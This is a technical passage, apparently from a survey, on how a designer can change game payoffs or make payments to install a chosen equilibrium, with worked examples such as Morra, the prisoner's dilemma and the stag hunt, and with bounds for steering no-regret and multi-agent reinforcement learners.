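Uniform play is now the only equilibrium, at a total cost of 0.08. Any nonzero $\varepsilon$ would have worked, so the designer can make the cost arbitrarily small but not zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, the cost approaches the lowest possible level as $\iota$ and $\lambda$ shrink.

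The two margins are not independent when the target leaves some actions unused. A negative $\varepsilon$ makes those actions more attractive by up to $\lambda$, so the designer should keep $\lambda$ no larger than $\iota$. The guarantee printed in Wu's dissertation omits this condition.

An approximate solver may not find an equilibrium made unique this way. In the new four-action game, a player who tosses a coin between actions 1 and 3 loses at most 0.005 per round on average, so a method that computes equilibria only to within 0.01 might return that mix instead. The theorem assumes exact solutions, so a designer who expects approximate ones would need a larger $\varepsilon$ and would have to change the rewards more.

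Small errors in a published table matter less when the game is far from failing the tests. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that when a game has a unique equilibrium, all sufficiently close games do too, and that the probabilities on the used actions change continuously with the payoffs. Only entries in which at least one player uses a target action have to be close. With ten actions per player and three in use, that is 51 of the 100 entries. However, the allowed error can be very small. In the four-action example, changing eight entries by 0.01 restores the original game and all its equilibria.

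### Making Morra fair

To make Morra fair, Wu and colleagues keep the original mixes of 7/12 and 5/12 and set the value to zero. The indifference equations then leave one free number, $t$:

$$\begin{pmatrix} t & -1.4\,t\\ -1.4\,t & 1.96\,t\end{pmatrix}.$$

The total change is smallest at $t=100/49$, where the bottom-right entry stays at 4. Rounded to two decimals, the new table is:

| | One | Two |
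|---|---|---|
| **One** | 2.04 | −2.86 |
| **Two** | −2.86 | 4 |

Three entries change, by 0.04, 0.14 and 0.14. The exact cost is $16/49$, or about 0.327. The rounded table has the intended equilibrium but is not perfectly fair, because player 1 still loses 1/600 per round.

Adding 1/12 to every entry would also make the game fair without moving the equilibrium, for a total change of 1/3. The optimization's total change is only about 2% smaller. Optimization is more useful when the designer wants to change how people play.

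### Making a five-action game simpler

Rock-Paper-Scissors-Fire-Water adds two actions to the usual three. Fire beats rock, paper and scissors, all three of them beat water, and water beats fire:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Fire | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Fire** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
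| **Water** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the game's only equilibrium, players choose fire and water a third of the time each and the other three actions a ninth of the time each. Wu and colleagues want players to choose all five equally often, which is easier for people.

For uniform play to be an equilibrium, all five actions must earn the same amount against a uniform opponent. Each action earns its row total divided by five, so the row totals must be equal. They start at 0, 0, 0, 2 and −2, and making them equal requires changes that add up to at least 4, whatever the common total. Wu and colleagues reach this minimum by tripling the payoffs between fire and water, so that fire loses 3 to water instead of 1. Uniform play is then the only equilibrium.

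They compare this with Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard, a well-known five-action game in which every action beats two others and loses to two. Its equilibrium is also uniform play. Converting the original game into this one requires reversing two results. Each reversal changes two entries by 2, so the total change is 8.

The lower-cost solution works only if the designer can set rewards outside the original range of −1 to 1. Within that range, fire already loses as much as possible to water, so the designer would have to weaken fire's wins over the other three actions. That would unbalance those actions' payoffs and require further changes. The minimum cost is then 8, and Rock-Paper-Scissors-Spock-Lizard is one of the solutions that achieve it.

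### What the designer pays if the game continues

These totals are one-time costs. Wu and colleagues also allow a cost that weights the change to each entry by $p_i\,q_j$, the probability that the players reach that entry at equilibrium. Changing an entry that involves an unused action therefore adds nothing to this cost. The weighted cost is closer to the play cost once the players have settled into the equilibrium.

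On this measure, installing a mixed target can change the rewards players receive much more than installing a pure one, which often leaves those rewards unchanged once everyone plays the target. If a mixed target uses every action, players keep reaching every entry, including the changed ones. In fair Morra, the designer must change rewards by at least 1/12 per round on average, because player 1's average reward has to rise by that much. In the five-action game, each of the 25 entries comes up equally often, so the two changes of 2 change rewards by an average of 4/25, or 0.16, per round for as long as the game lasts.

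### Games with many states and periods

In a zero-sum Markov game, the target is the only Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when it is the only equilibrium of every stage game. Both players must therefore use the same number of actions in each state and period, although that number can vary across stages. The range of acceptable total values must include a value strictly between $-Hb$ and $Hb$.

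The constraints of the relaxed problem stay linear because the transition probabilities are fixed and the values of later stages appear only in sums. After solving the relaxed problem, the designer adds a separate random multiple of extended rock-paper-scissors to each stage. Each addition leaves its stage's value unchanged, so it does not affect earlier stages.

If the designer has no target for the total value and the cost is a sum over stages, Wu and colleagues say that it can solve one small problem per stage, starting with the last period and working backward. This always produces a game with the right equilibrium, but, as with the dominance method, it can cost more than solving all the stages together, even when the later stages need no changes of their own. Suppose that the target for the first period is for both players to toss fair coins, and that its stage game is:

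| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 0 | −2 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 |

Raising both entries in the top row by 1 would turn this game into matching pennies. That is a total change of 2, and no smaller change to the first-period rewards works. But suppose the game always moves to a state X when player 1 plays heads, and the target in X is a pure profile that is safe by a wide margin. Raising the target reward in X by 1 makes X worth 1 more to player 1, which raises both entries in the top row by 1. The total change is then 1, but a designer working backward would leave X unchanged and make the total change of 2 in the first period.

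### How large a game the method can handle

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on square tables with 2 to 512 actions per player and rewards drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. They tried five tables of each size, with random targets that used one action, half of the actions or all of them. At the largest size, the linear program took about 10 seconds on a laptop. A table of that size has 262,144 entries, although they describe this result as handling millions of variables.

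In a separate test, they ran the Markov version on random games with ten states, two actions per player and up to 512 periods, so the largest had 5,120 stage games. They report that the algorithm remained efficient and its solutions were correct.

In both tests, Wu and colleagues judged success by checking the two conditions for uniqueness, without having any players compute or learn an equilibrium. By the theorem, this check is sufficient if players solve the table exactly. It does not establish how closely people or learning algorithms would follow a mixed equilibrium installed this way, because at equilibrium a player loses nothing by using its target actions in the wrong proportions.

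## Changing payoffs during repeated play

When players learn a game by playing it, a designer who wants a pure target can reduce the cost per round almost to zero. Ma and colleagues give a method that works for any number of players and any pure target. The designer wants all the players to be on target in all but a vanishing share of $T$ rounds, at a total play cost that grows more slowly than $T$:

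$$\mathbb E[N_T(a^*)]=T-o(T),\qquad \mathbb E[C_T]=o(T).$$

Here $N_T(a^*)$ is the number of rounds in which everyone plays the target, $C_T$ is the play cost, and $o(T)$ is any amount that becomes negligible relative to $T$ as $T$ grows.

If the designer leaves the target's own rewards unchanged, it incurs no cost in rounds where the agents play the target, and at most a fixed cost in any other round. To keep the total cost low, it then only has to make other rounds rare, which it does by making the target dominant with a fixed margin.

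### Payments from players off target to players on target

Let $d(a)$ be the number of players who choose their target action in the joint action $a$. Ma and colleagues set the new rewards to

$$R_i(a)=\begin{cases}R^{\circ}_i(a^*)+\Big(1-\dfrac{d(a)}{n}\Big)\rho & \text{if } a_i=a_i^*,\\[2mm] R^{\circ}_i(a^*)-\dfrac{d(a)}{n}\,\rho & \text{if } a_i\neq a_i^*.\end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the number $\rho$, which is unrelated to the half-widths in the sections on recorded data. Under the formula, every player first receives their original reward for the target, whatever anyone plays. Then each player who is off target pays $\rho/n$ to each player who is on target.

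To check dominance, suppose that $k$ of the other players are on target. A player who joins them brings $d$ to $k+1$, and a player who doesn't leaves it at $k$. The difference between the two rewards is

$$\Big(1-\frac{k+1}{n}\Big)\rho+\frac{k}{n}\,\rho=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\rho.$$

The target action is therefore better by the same amount whatever the others do. When everyone plays their target action, $d=n$ and the adjustment is zero, so the target entry keeps its original rewards.

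Ma and colleagues call this the interior design, because the target's rewards must lie at least $\rho$ inside both ends of the allowed range. This requirement is slightly stricter than necessary, because no adjustment is larger than $(1-1/n)\rho$. With two players, the designer could therefore double both $\rho$ and the margin without leaving the range.

The adjustments are payments between players, so they add up to zero for every joint action. A zero-sum target therefore gives a zero-sum game, and with two players the average strategies of no-regret learners approach the target as a Nash equilibrium. The players also can't gain as a group by leaving the target, because the total reward is the same for every joint action. This removes the incentive to collude that Monderer and Tennenholtz's free promises can create.

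### From regret to rounds off target

The bound on off-target rounds takes only a few lines. In any round where player $i$ is off target, its target action would have earned exactly $(1-1/n)\rho$ more. The target action is also the best fixed action in hindsight, so the player's regret is this margin multiplied by its number of off-target rounds. A round is off target only if at least one player is, so adding up over the players gives

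$$T-\mathbb E[N_T(a^*)]\ \le\ \frac{n}{(n-1)\rho}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)].$$

If regret grows like $T^{\alpha}$, the bound on the number of off-target rounds and the play cost are of the same order. Players with lower regret are therefore easier to steer. The designer needs to know $\alpha$ to predict the cost of the design, but not to build this table.

To calculate the bound, the designer needs a regret guarantee for a particular algorithm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, give one for EXP3.P. This algorithm keeps a running estimate of the total reward each action would have earned. After each round, it divides the reward it received by the probability with which it chose that action, to compensate for the rounds in which it chose other actions. It then chooses actions with probabilities that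 rise exponentially with their estimated totals, except in a small share of rounds, when it chooses uniformly at random.

Those estimates can vary a great deal when an action has a low probability, so EXP3.P also adds a small bonus to every action's estimate. This makes it possible to prove a regret bound that holds even when the other players react to what the learner did earlier. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is

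$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \le\ 5.15\sqrt{TA\ln A}+\sqrt{\frac{TA}{\ln A}}.$$

If the rewards span a wider range, the bound is multiplied by the width of that range. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ on every problem, so $\alpha=1/2$ is the best rate a designer can count on from this kind of learner.

### The prisoner's dilemma with ρ = 1

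In the prisoner's dilemma, the target reward is −2 and the original rewards run from −5 to −1, so $\rho$ can be 1. If exactly one prisoner betrays, the formula gives −1.5 to the silent one and −2.5 to the betrayer. If both betray, neither is playing the target action, so neither receives a payment and both get −2.

That last change is unnecessary, because the original −4 each already discourages mutual betrayal. Ma and colleagues therefore add an optional step called thresholding. A player who takes the target action gets the larger of the original and new rewards, and a player who doesn't gets the smaller. The −4s then stay the same, while −5 becomes −1.5 and −1 becomes −2.5, as in the changed dilemma used earlier to illustrate play cost. Thresholding can only reduce the changes and widen the margins, but the new game may not be zero-sum even if the original is.

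Ma and colleagues' table has a one-time cost of 10, while the minimum for the same margin is 6. Neither design costs anything once both prisoners stay silent. A round with exactly one betrayer costs 5 under their table and 3 under the minimum-cost design, which raises the silent prisoner's reward only to −3.5. But the minimum-cost design makes silence only 0.5 better than betrayal against a betrayer, instead of 2.5, so prisoners who start out betraying would have less reason to stop. Ma and colleagues don't compare the two designs, and it isn't obvious which would have the lower total cost.

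With $\rho=1$, the regret bound allows about $124\sqrt T$ off-target rounds. For $T=10^4$ this is 12,400, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. For $T=10^7$ it is about 393,000, or 3.9% of rounds.

Play cost measures the size of the changes, not the money the designer spends. In a round with one betrayer, the designer pays 3.5 to the silent prisoner and takes 1.5 from the betrayer, so its net payment is 2. The changes must remain in force after the prisoners learn to stay silent, or no-regret learners would eventually return to betrayal.

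### Why the target should dominate in one step

A designer could try to save money by making silence dominant for only one prisoner. Suppose silence dominates by a margin of 0.5 for prisoner 1, but is better by 0.5 for prisoner 2 only when prisoner 1 stays silent. The one-time cost is then 4.5 instead of 6. Once prisoner 1 has learned to stay silent, prisoner 2 should learn to do the same.

The regret argument still gives a bound here, but a weaker one. Prisoner 2 loses 0.5 each time it betrays a silent partner and gains 1 each time it betrays a betrayer. If prisoner 1 betrays in $B_1$ rounds, prisoner 2 may therefore betray in up to $2\,\mathrm{Reg}_2+3B_1$ rounds. In a longer chain, where each player has a reason to adopt the target only after the previous one does, the bound roughly triples at every step, so nine further steps would multiply it by nearly 20,000.

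*Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) studies games that players can solve by repeatedly discarding dominated actions. It proves that a broad class of standard no-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to do this. An action may do well for a long time before changes in the other players' behavior make it bad, and its accumulated rewards then make the learner slow to drop it. The paper avoids this problem with a version of EXP3 that gives older rewards less weight, but a designer who doesn't choose the players' algorithms can't rely on that. The designer can instead avoid the problem by making every target action dominant from the start.

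### When the target reward is at the end of the range

In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the designer wants player 1 to play rock and player 2 to play paper. Player 1 then loses every round and gets −1, the lowest reward in the game. The designer can't lower the rewards for paper or scissors below −1, so a fixed reward table can't make rock strictly better for player 1 unless it raises the reward for rock even when both players play their target actions.

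Ma and colleagues' boundary design does this with changes that shrink over time. The designer first picks a reward for each player that lies inside the range and applies the interior design as if those were the target's original rewards. This gives a source game $\underline R$ in which the target dominates. In the destination game, every joint action simply pays the target's original rewards. The game in round $t$ is a weighted average of the two:

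$$R^t_i(a)=w_t\,\underline R_i(a)+(1-w_t)\,R^{\circ}_i(a^*),\qquad w_t=t^{\alpha+\varepsilon-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and $1-\alpha$ that the designer chooses. Since the destination game treats all actions alike, the whole margin comes from the source game, and it is $(1-1/n)\rho\,w_t$ in round $t$.

For rock-paper-scissors, Ma and colleagues build the source game around a reward of 0 for both players, with $\rho=1$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, player 1's rewards are as follows, and player 2's are the negatives:

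| Round | Both on target | Only player 2 off target | Only player 1 off target | Both off target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **1,000** | −0.75 | −0.62 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| **10,000,000** | −0.96 | −0.94 | −0.98 | −0.96 |

In the first round, the target is a tie instead of a loss, and player 1 gets 0.5 more for rock than for any other action. By round ten million, player 1 gets almost the original −1 at the target, and only 0.02 more for rock than for any other action.

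The designer must not reduce the margin too quickly. If the margins over all $T$ rounds added up to less than the learners' allowed regret, the learners could stay off target the whole time and still count as no-regret learners. With the weights above, the sum of the margins grows like $T^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, which is faster than the allowed regret.

A simple argument gives the number of off-target rounds. The weight is smallest in the last round, so each off-target round adds at least $(1-1/n)\rho\,w_T$ to a player's regret. The player can therefore be off target in at most

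$$\frac{n}{(n-1)\rho}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(T)}{w_T}=O\big(T^{\alpha}\cdot T^{1-\alpha-\varepsilon}\big)=O(T^{1-\varepsilon})$$

rounds. Ma and colleagues reach the same rate by a longer calculation.

The play cost now has two parts. Off-target rounds cost a bounded amount each, which adds up to order $T^{1-\varepsilon}$. On-target rounds cost an amount proportional to $w_t$, which adds up to order $T^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$. A larger $\varepsilon$ keeps the margin wider for longer, so the players are on target more often, but the designer pays more each time they are. The two parts grow at the same rate when

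$$1-\varepsilon=\alpha+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}.$$

The total cost is then of order $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. For EXP3.P, the best $\varepsilon$ is 1/4 and the cost grows like $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{1/2}$ in the interior design. If $T$ increases a thousandfold, the bound on the cost per round falls by a factor of about 32 in the interior design but only about 5.6 in the boundary design.

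The choice of rewards for the source game matters less. Moving them closer to the target's original rewards reduces the changes needed in on-target rounds, but it also limits $\rho$ to smaller values. In rock-paper-scissors, this would have about the same effect as multiplying every weight by a constant. Ma and colleagues leave the best choice to future work.

### Whether a designer could do better

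Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, study the same problem with a single learner that sees only the reward of the action it chose. They also prove that a designer whose method works on every learner with regret of order $T^{\alpha}$ must, in some cases, change the rewards by a total of at least order $T^{\alpha}$.

The hard case is a slow version of EXP3, whose probabilities change only as its losses add up. The slower its learning rate, the larger the losses needed to change them. If an action never causes a loss in the original problem, the designer has to create all the losses that drive the learner away from it. For a learner whose regret guarantee is only $T^{\alpha}$, these losses can total order $T^{\alpha}$. The proof is for one learner, but the same obstacle would arise in a game where a player's original rewards don't depend on what the others do.

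The interior design therefore achieves the best possible growth rate for a designer who doesn't know the algorithm. For targets at the end of the range, a gap remains between the lower bound of $T^{\alpha}$ and the boundary design's $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$. Ma and Zhou leave the same gap open in their single-learner problem.

### Using only wins and losses

A reward of −0.75 would look odd in rock-paper-scissors and could make players suspicious. Ma and colleagues' discrete design replaces each such reward with a lottery between the game's lowest and highest rewards, with the same average. A player who should get −0.75 instead wins with probability 1/8 and loses with probability 7/8.

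The target is still dominant in expectation, and the learners adapt to averages. In round ten million of the example above, if player 2 plays paper, player 1 wins 2% of the time with rock and 1% of the time with anything else. The change can't be detected from a single round, but a learner that tracks its results still has a reason to prefer rock.

The lottery does not raise the expected cost of an on-target round. Player 1 originally gets −1 at the target, so raising this to −0.75 costs 0.25 in every round, while the lottery costs 2 in one round out of eight on average, which is also 0.25 per round. The lottery does cost more when the original outcome is a tie, because it never produces ties and so always changes the reward by 1.

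Ma and colleagues run a separate lottery for each player, so both players may be told they lost the same round, and that round is then not zero-sum. In a two-player game like this one, the designer could avoid this by running one lottery and giving the second player the opposite result.

### Simulations with four games

Ma and colleagues simulated these designs with EXP3.P players for 10,000 to 10 million rounds and averaged five trials for each setting. The table below gives the share of rounds in which all players chose their target actions and the play cost per round. Both rock-paper-scissors rows use $\varepsilon=0.3$.

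| | $T=10^4$ | $T=10^5$ | $T=10^6$ | $T=10^7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer's dilemma** | 60%, 0.98 | 82%, 0.44 | 94%, 0.15 | 98%, 0.05 |
| **Shared pasture** | 41%, 9.4 | 77%, 4.2 | 92%, 1.4 | 98%, 0.5 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 85%, 0.71 | 94%, 0.28 | 98%, 0.09 | 99%, 0.03 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors, boundary design** | 34%, 1.7 | 60%, 1.2 | 76%, 0.73 | 88%, 0.40 |
| **Rock-paper-scissors, discrete design** | 35%, 1.7 | 59%, 1.2 | 75%, 0.79 | 88%, 0.41 |

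The total cost still rises with the number of rounds, even though the cost per round falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rises from about 7,100 in the shortest runs to about 300,000 in the longest, or roughly 42 times as much for 1,000 times as many rounds. Growth at the $\sqrt T$ rate would give about 32 times, and rounding in the published costs could account for part of the difference. In the shorter runs, the cost is nearly 5 per off-target round, so in almost all of those rounds only one prisoner betrayed.

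The simulated players did much better than the theory guarantees. In the longest prisoner's dilemma runs, they were off target in about 1% of rounds, while the bound was 3.9%. For rock-paper-scissors with $\varepsilon=0.3$, the bound is about $88\,T^{0.7}$ rounds, which exceeds the total number of rounds at the three shorter run lengths. At $T=10^7$ the bound is 70% of rounds, and the players were off target in 12%.

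The volunteer's dilemma has three players. If at least one volunteers, each player who doesn't gets 1 and each volunteer gets 0. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets −10. The target is for all three to volunteer, and with $\rho=1$ the new rewards are:

| Number of other volunteers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volunteer** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Don't volunteer** | −10 | −1/3 | −2/3 |

Volunteering now earns a player at least 2/3 more than free riding, whatever the others do. In a round with one free rider, the absolute changes in reward add up to $7/3$, because that player's reward falls from 1 to −2/3 and each of the two volunteers gets an extra 1/3.

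In the original game's pure equilibria, exactly one player volunteers, and the three players' rewards add up to 2. The target, in which everyone volunteers, treats the players equally, but their rewards add up to 0. These rewards don't support Ma and colleagues' presentation of the game as a case where a benevolent designer improves social welfare.

In the shared pasture game, the target of ten sheep each does raise the total. Ma and colleagues' design leaves the rewards for most of the 256 joint actions unchanged because they are already low enough. It raises a farmer's reward for grazing ten sheep when the other farmer grazes a different number, and lowers the reward for grazing more than ten when the other grazes ten or fewer.

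The costs in this game are higher partly because the rewards are larger, ranging from 0 to about 58. Learning also takes longer because each farmer has 16 actions to try. With the standard settings for a run of 10,000 rounds, EXP3.P chooses at random in about 7% of rounds, so even if both farmers already preferred the target, they would both play it in only about 87% of rounds. With the standard settings for 10 million rounds, EXP3.P chooses at random in only about 0.2% of rounds.

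Whether the design is worthwhile depends on how long the game lasts. Moving from 12 sheep each to 10 raises the farmers' combined reward by about 4.5 per round. In the shortest runs, the designer changes rewards by 9.4 per round, about twice that gain. The change and the gain are still close at 100,000 rounds, and the change is clearly smaller only at a million. If a round is one yearly grazing season, even the shortest run lasts 10,000 years, so the results are more relevant to software that repeats a decision many times a day.

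The discrete design gives almost the same results as the boundary design. On average, most of its on-target costs match those of the boundary design, and the extra cost of replacing ties matters less as the players spend more time on target.

Ma and colleagues report no runs without a designer, but Ma and Zhou report such runs for a single learner. In their easier example, one action always has a loss of 0.5 and the other a loss of 0. Over a million rounds, EXP3 chose the worse action 1.5% of the time without a designer and 98.5% of the time when the designer promoted it.

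All the players in Ma and colleagues' simulations use the same algorithm. The theorem also covers groups whose players use different no-regret algorithms, but the simulations don't show how quickly such groups would reach the target. The theorem doesn't cover players who plan ahead across rounds instead of minimizing regret.

### The best ε in theory and in simulation

For EXP3.P, the cost should in theory be lowest at $\varepsilon=0.25$, but in the rock-paper-scissors simulations it was lowest somewhere between 0.3 and 0.4. Ma and colleagues suspected that the runs were too short, so they tried up to 100 million rounds. The best $\varepsilon$ moved closer to 0.25 as $T$ grew, and they expect it to be exactly 0.25 for some larger $T$, such as $10^{10}$.

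The formula for the cost suggests that this would take much longer. The theory compares only growth rates and ignores the constants in front of them. If off-target rounds cost $c_1T^{1-\varepsilon}$ in total and on-target rounds cost $c_2T^{\alpha+\varepsilon}$, the sum is smallest at

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{2}+\frac{\ln(c_1/c_2)}{2\ln T}.$$

An off-target round can cost much more than an on-target one, so $c_1$ is probably larger than $c_2$, which would make the best $\varepsilon$ larger than 0.25. The difference shrinks slowly, in inverse proportion to the logarithm of $T$. If the best value is 0.35 at $T=10^7$, it would still be 0.32 at $T=10^{10}$, and getting within 0.01 of 0.25 would take about $10^{70}$ rounds.

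Ma and Zhou found the lowest cost at 0.25 in their single-learner simulations, as the theory predicts. But they tried only 0.1, 0.25 and 0.4, so the true minimum could be some distance above or below 0.25. For a game of realistic length, a designer would do better to estimate the two constants from short trial runs than to use the theoretical value.

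## Working with payments only, a fixed reward range or an unknown game

The designer in Ma and colleagues' method can raise or lower any reward and knows the original game. Many designers have less freedom. Some can pay players but can't fine them, some have to keep rewards within their usual range, and some don't know what the players want or how they learn. Each restriction means that some targets require larger total reward changes and others become impossible to install.

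### Paying for a better equilibrium

The stag hunt is a game with a good equilibrium and a bad one. This version comes from *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024):

| | Hunt | Gather |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Gather** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Mutual hunting and mutual gathering are both strict Nash equilibria. Hunting is better for a player only if its partner hunts more than two-thirds of the time, so learners often end up gathering.

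A designer who can only make payments can promise 3 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting then beats gathering by 1 whatever the partner does. The designer pays only in rounds where one player hunts and the other gathers, so payments stop once both hunt. Each paid round adds 1 to the gatherer's regret, so for learners like EXP3.P the total payment grows no faster than $\sqrt T$.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, give a scheme that works for any pure Nash equilibrium, including one where a player would lose nothing by deviating. With original rewards between 0 and 1, a player who takes its target action receives

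$$p_i(a)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if everyone else is on target,}\\ 1+\alpha & \text{if someone else is off target.}\end{cases}$$

(Here $\alpha$ is a small bonus, unrelated to the regret rate.) The extra 1 makes up for anything the player could lose because others have left the target, and the bonus makes the target action better by at least $\alpha$ in every case. If no player's regret exceeds $\mathrm{Reg}(T)$, at most $n\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/\alpha$ rounds are off target, so the average payment to each player is at most

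$$\alpha+\frac{n\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{\alpha T}.$$

A larger bonus makes the players learn faster but costs more in every on-target round. The sum of the learning and payment terms is smallest when the two are equal. If regret is of order $\sqrt T$, this choice of bonus makes both the average payment and the share of off-target rounds shrink like $T^{-1/4}$.

For two players with regret $\sqrt T$, the published bound on the average payment falls from 0.57 over 10,000 rounds to 0.057 over 100 million, and the bound on off-target rounds falls from 28% to 2.8%. But the bound on the total payment to each player rises from about 5,700 to 5.7 million. This bound grows as $T^{3/4}$, the same rate as in Ma and colleagues' boundary design, and for a similar reason, since both designers pay a shrinking bonus in every on-target round.

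As in k-implementation, the payments can shrink to zero only if the target is already a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### Why a fixed total budget is not enough

Zhang and colleagues prove that a designer who spends only a fixed sum, however large, cannot guarantee that no-regret players will move to the good equilibrium.

Suppose the designer in the stag hunt has 1,000 to spend. A player who stops gathering while its partner continues drops from 2 to 0, so mutual gathering remains an equilibrium unless the designer promises a lone hunter more than 2. Whenever the designer does, the players can send out one hunter and collect the money, which they can do fewer than 500 times before the budget runs out. In all other rounds they both gather, which adds no regret because it is an equilibrium of that round's game. The rounds with a lone hunter add only a limited amount of regret, so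 the players still count as no-regret learners, although they hardly ever hunt together.

These players were constructed to exhaust the budget, and ordinary learning algorithms may be much easier to steer. Once both players hunt often enough, an algorithm that moves gradually toward whichever action currently earns more will keep hunting without further payments. The theorem rules out a fixed budget only for a designer who knows nothing about the players except that their regret is low.

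### What the designer can see

In a one-shot game, the designer learns everything relevant by observing the players' actions. In many other games, players move in turn, often without knowing everything that has happened so far. Game theorists call these extensive-form games and draw them as trees. A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point in the tree, but the designer sees only the choices along one path in a single round of play.

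If the designer sees full strategies, Zhang and colleagues get the same $T^{-1/4}$ rates as in one-shot games, with a fixed cap on the payment in any round. The designer pays each player a small bonus for following the target and compensates each player for what the others do, so that the player's reward is the same as if the others had all followed the target.

If the designer sees only the path of play, no fixed cap works for every game. The proof uses a stag hunt with $n$ players. Chance selects one of $n+1$ cases with equal probability, and the players can't tell which. In $n$ of the cases, only one player moves, and gets 1/2 for hunting hare and 0 for hunting stag. In the remaining case, the players move one after another, starting with a random player. Everyone gets 1 if all hunt stag, but the game ends as soon as one hunts hare, and everyone gets 0.

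Suppose everyone hunts hare and the designer wants to persuade one player to switch. The designer could pay that player for hunting stag when it moves alone, but the player also moves alone when everyone is on target, so those payments would never stop. Otherwise, the designer can pay only when the player moves first in the group case, hunts stag, and sees the next player hunt hare. This happens with probability $1/(n(n+1))$, while switching lowers the player's reward by $1/(2(n+1))$ on average. The payment must therefore be at least $n/2$, which is 50 times the largest reward in a game with 100 players.

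The designer can still succeed if the cap rises with the length of play. It pays everyone a small bonus when the whole path is on target, and otherwise makes a large payment to each player who stayed on target. Since these payments may not make the target dominant, each player's incentive depends on how often the others are already on target, which makes the proof harder. The rates compare as follows, for learners with regret of order $\sqrt T$:

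| What the designer sees | Average payment | Distance from target | Cap on one payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full strategies, or a one-shot game** | $T^{-1/4}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | fixed |
| **Only the path of play** | $T^{-1/8}$ | $T^{-1/4}$ | grows like $T^{1/8}$ |

Halving the bound on the average payment takes 16 times as many rounds at the first rate and 256 times as many at the second.

Much smaller payments worked in simulations. Zhang and colleagues tested the path-only method on several benchmark games with players that ran CFR+, a regret-minimizing algorithm for large games with hidden information. The theorem's settings were too extreme to be practical, so the researchers fixed the large payment and adjusted the bonus according to how far the players still were from the target. In most of the games, a large payment of no more than 8 brought the players to the exact equilibrium in a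 finite number of rounds.

Payments alone cannot install every mixed target. Suppose two players each get 1 for choosing the same action and −1 for choosing different ones, and the designer wants each to choose by tossing a fair coin. If the players choose a pure equilibrium whenever a round's game has one, then in each such round they either match or collect at least 2 each for not matching. The designer could remove all the pure equilibria, but only by promising payments so large that the players would keep collecting some of them.

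Private recommendations, like those in Monderer and Tennenholtz's scheme, solve this problem. Following the recommendations is a pure strategy in a larger game that includes them, so the results for pure targets apply.

### Rewards that must stay in their original range

A designer who can lower rewards may still have to keep them within the game's usual range, because a reward outside that range would be easy to notice. Liu and Lai study this restriction in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their players learn over many episodes of a Markov game in which every average reward lies between 0 and 1, before and after the changes.

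If the target action already pays a player the minimum reward, the designer can't make any other action worse. In a one-shot game, the designer can still make other actions tie with the target, and the boundary design breaks the tie with a temporary bonus. In a Markov game, even a tie may be impossible because a player who deviates may reach a better state.

Liu and Lai prove this with a two-period game in which two players each cooperate or defect, and the target is for both to always defect. In the first period, mutual defection gives each player a reward of 0.2. It then leads to state X with probability 0.9 and to state Y with probability 0.1, while any other pair of actions reverses these probabilities. In the second period, the reward for mutual defection is 0.1 in X and 0.9 in Y.

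Following the target is therefore worth $0.2+0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.38$. A player who cooperates in the first period and then returns to the target gets $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.9=0.82$ in the second period alone. So even if the designer cuts the first-period reward for cooperating to 0, deviating is worth more than twice as much.

The designer then has to change rewards that the players receive on target. The cheapest way to create a tie is to lower the reward for mutual defection in Y from 0.9 to 0.35, which makes both plans worth 0.325. Players on target reach Y in one episode out of ten, so this costs 0.055 per player per episode, or 1.1 million for both players over ten million episodes.

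The theorem applies only to designs in which each change depends on the current state, period and actions. A designer who remembered the first move could lower the rewards in Y only after a deviation, leaving them unchanged while the agents follow the target equilibrium. This might still fail with learners that keep a single value estimate for Y, because most of their experience of Y could come from episodes in which nobody deviated.

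### When reward changes are enough

Liu and Lai also give a condition under which changing rewards is enough. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the largest and smallest average rewards in the original game. For some $\eta>0$, the target must pay every player

$$R_{i,h}(s,\pi^*_h(s))\ \ge\ \eta+(H-h)\Delta$$

in every state and period. (The published version divides by $H-h$, which is zero in the last period.) The designer then sets the average rewards to

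$$\tilde R_{i,h}(s,a)=\begin{cases}R_{i,h}(s,\pi^*_h(s)) & \text{if } a_i=\pi^*_{i,h}(s),\\ R_{i,h}(s,\pi^*_h(s))-\eta-(H-h)\Delta & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

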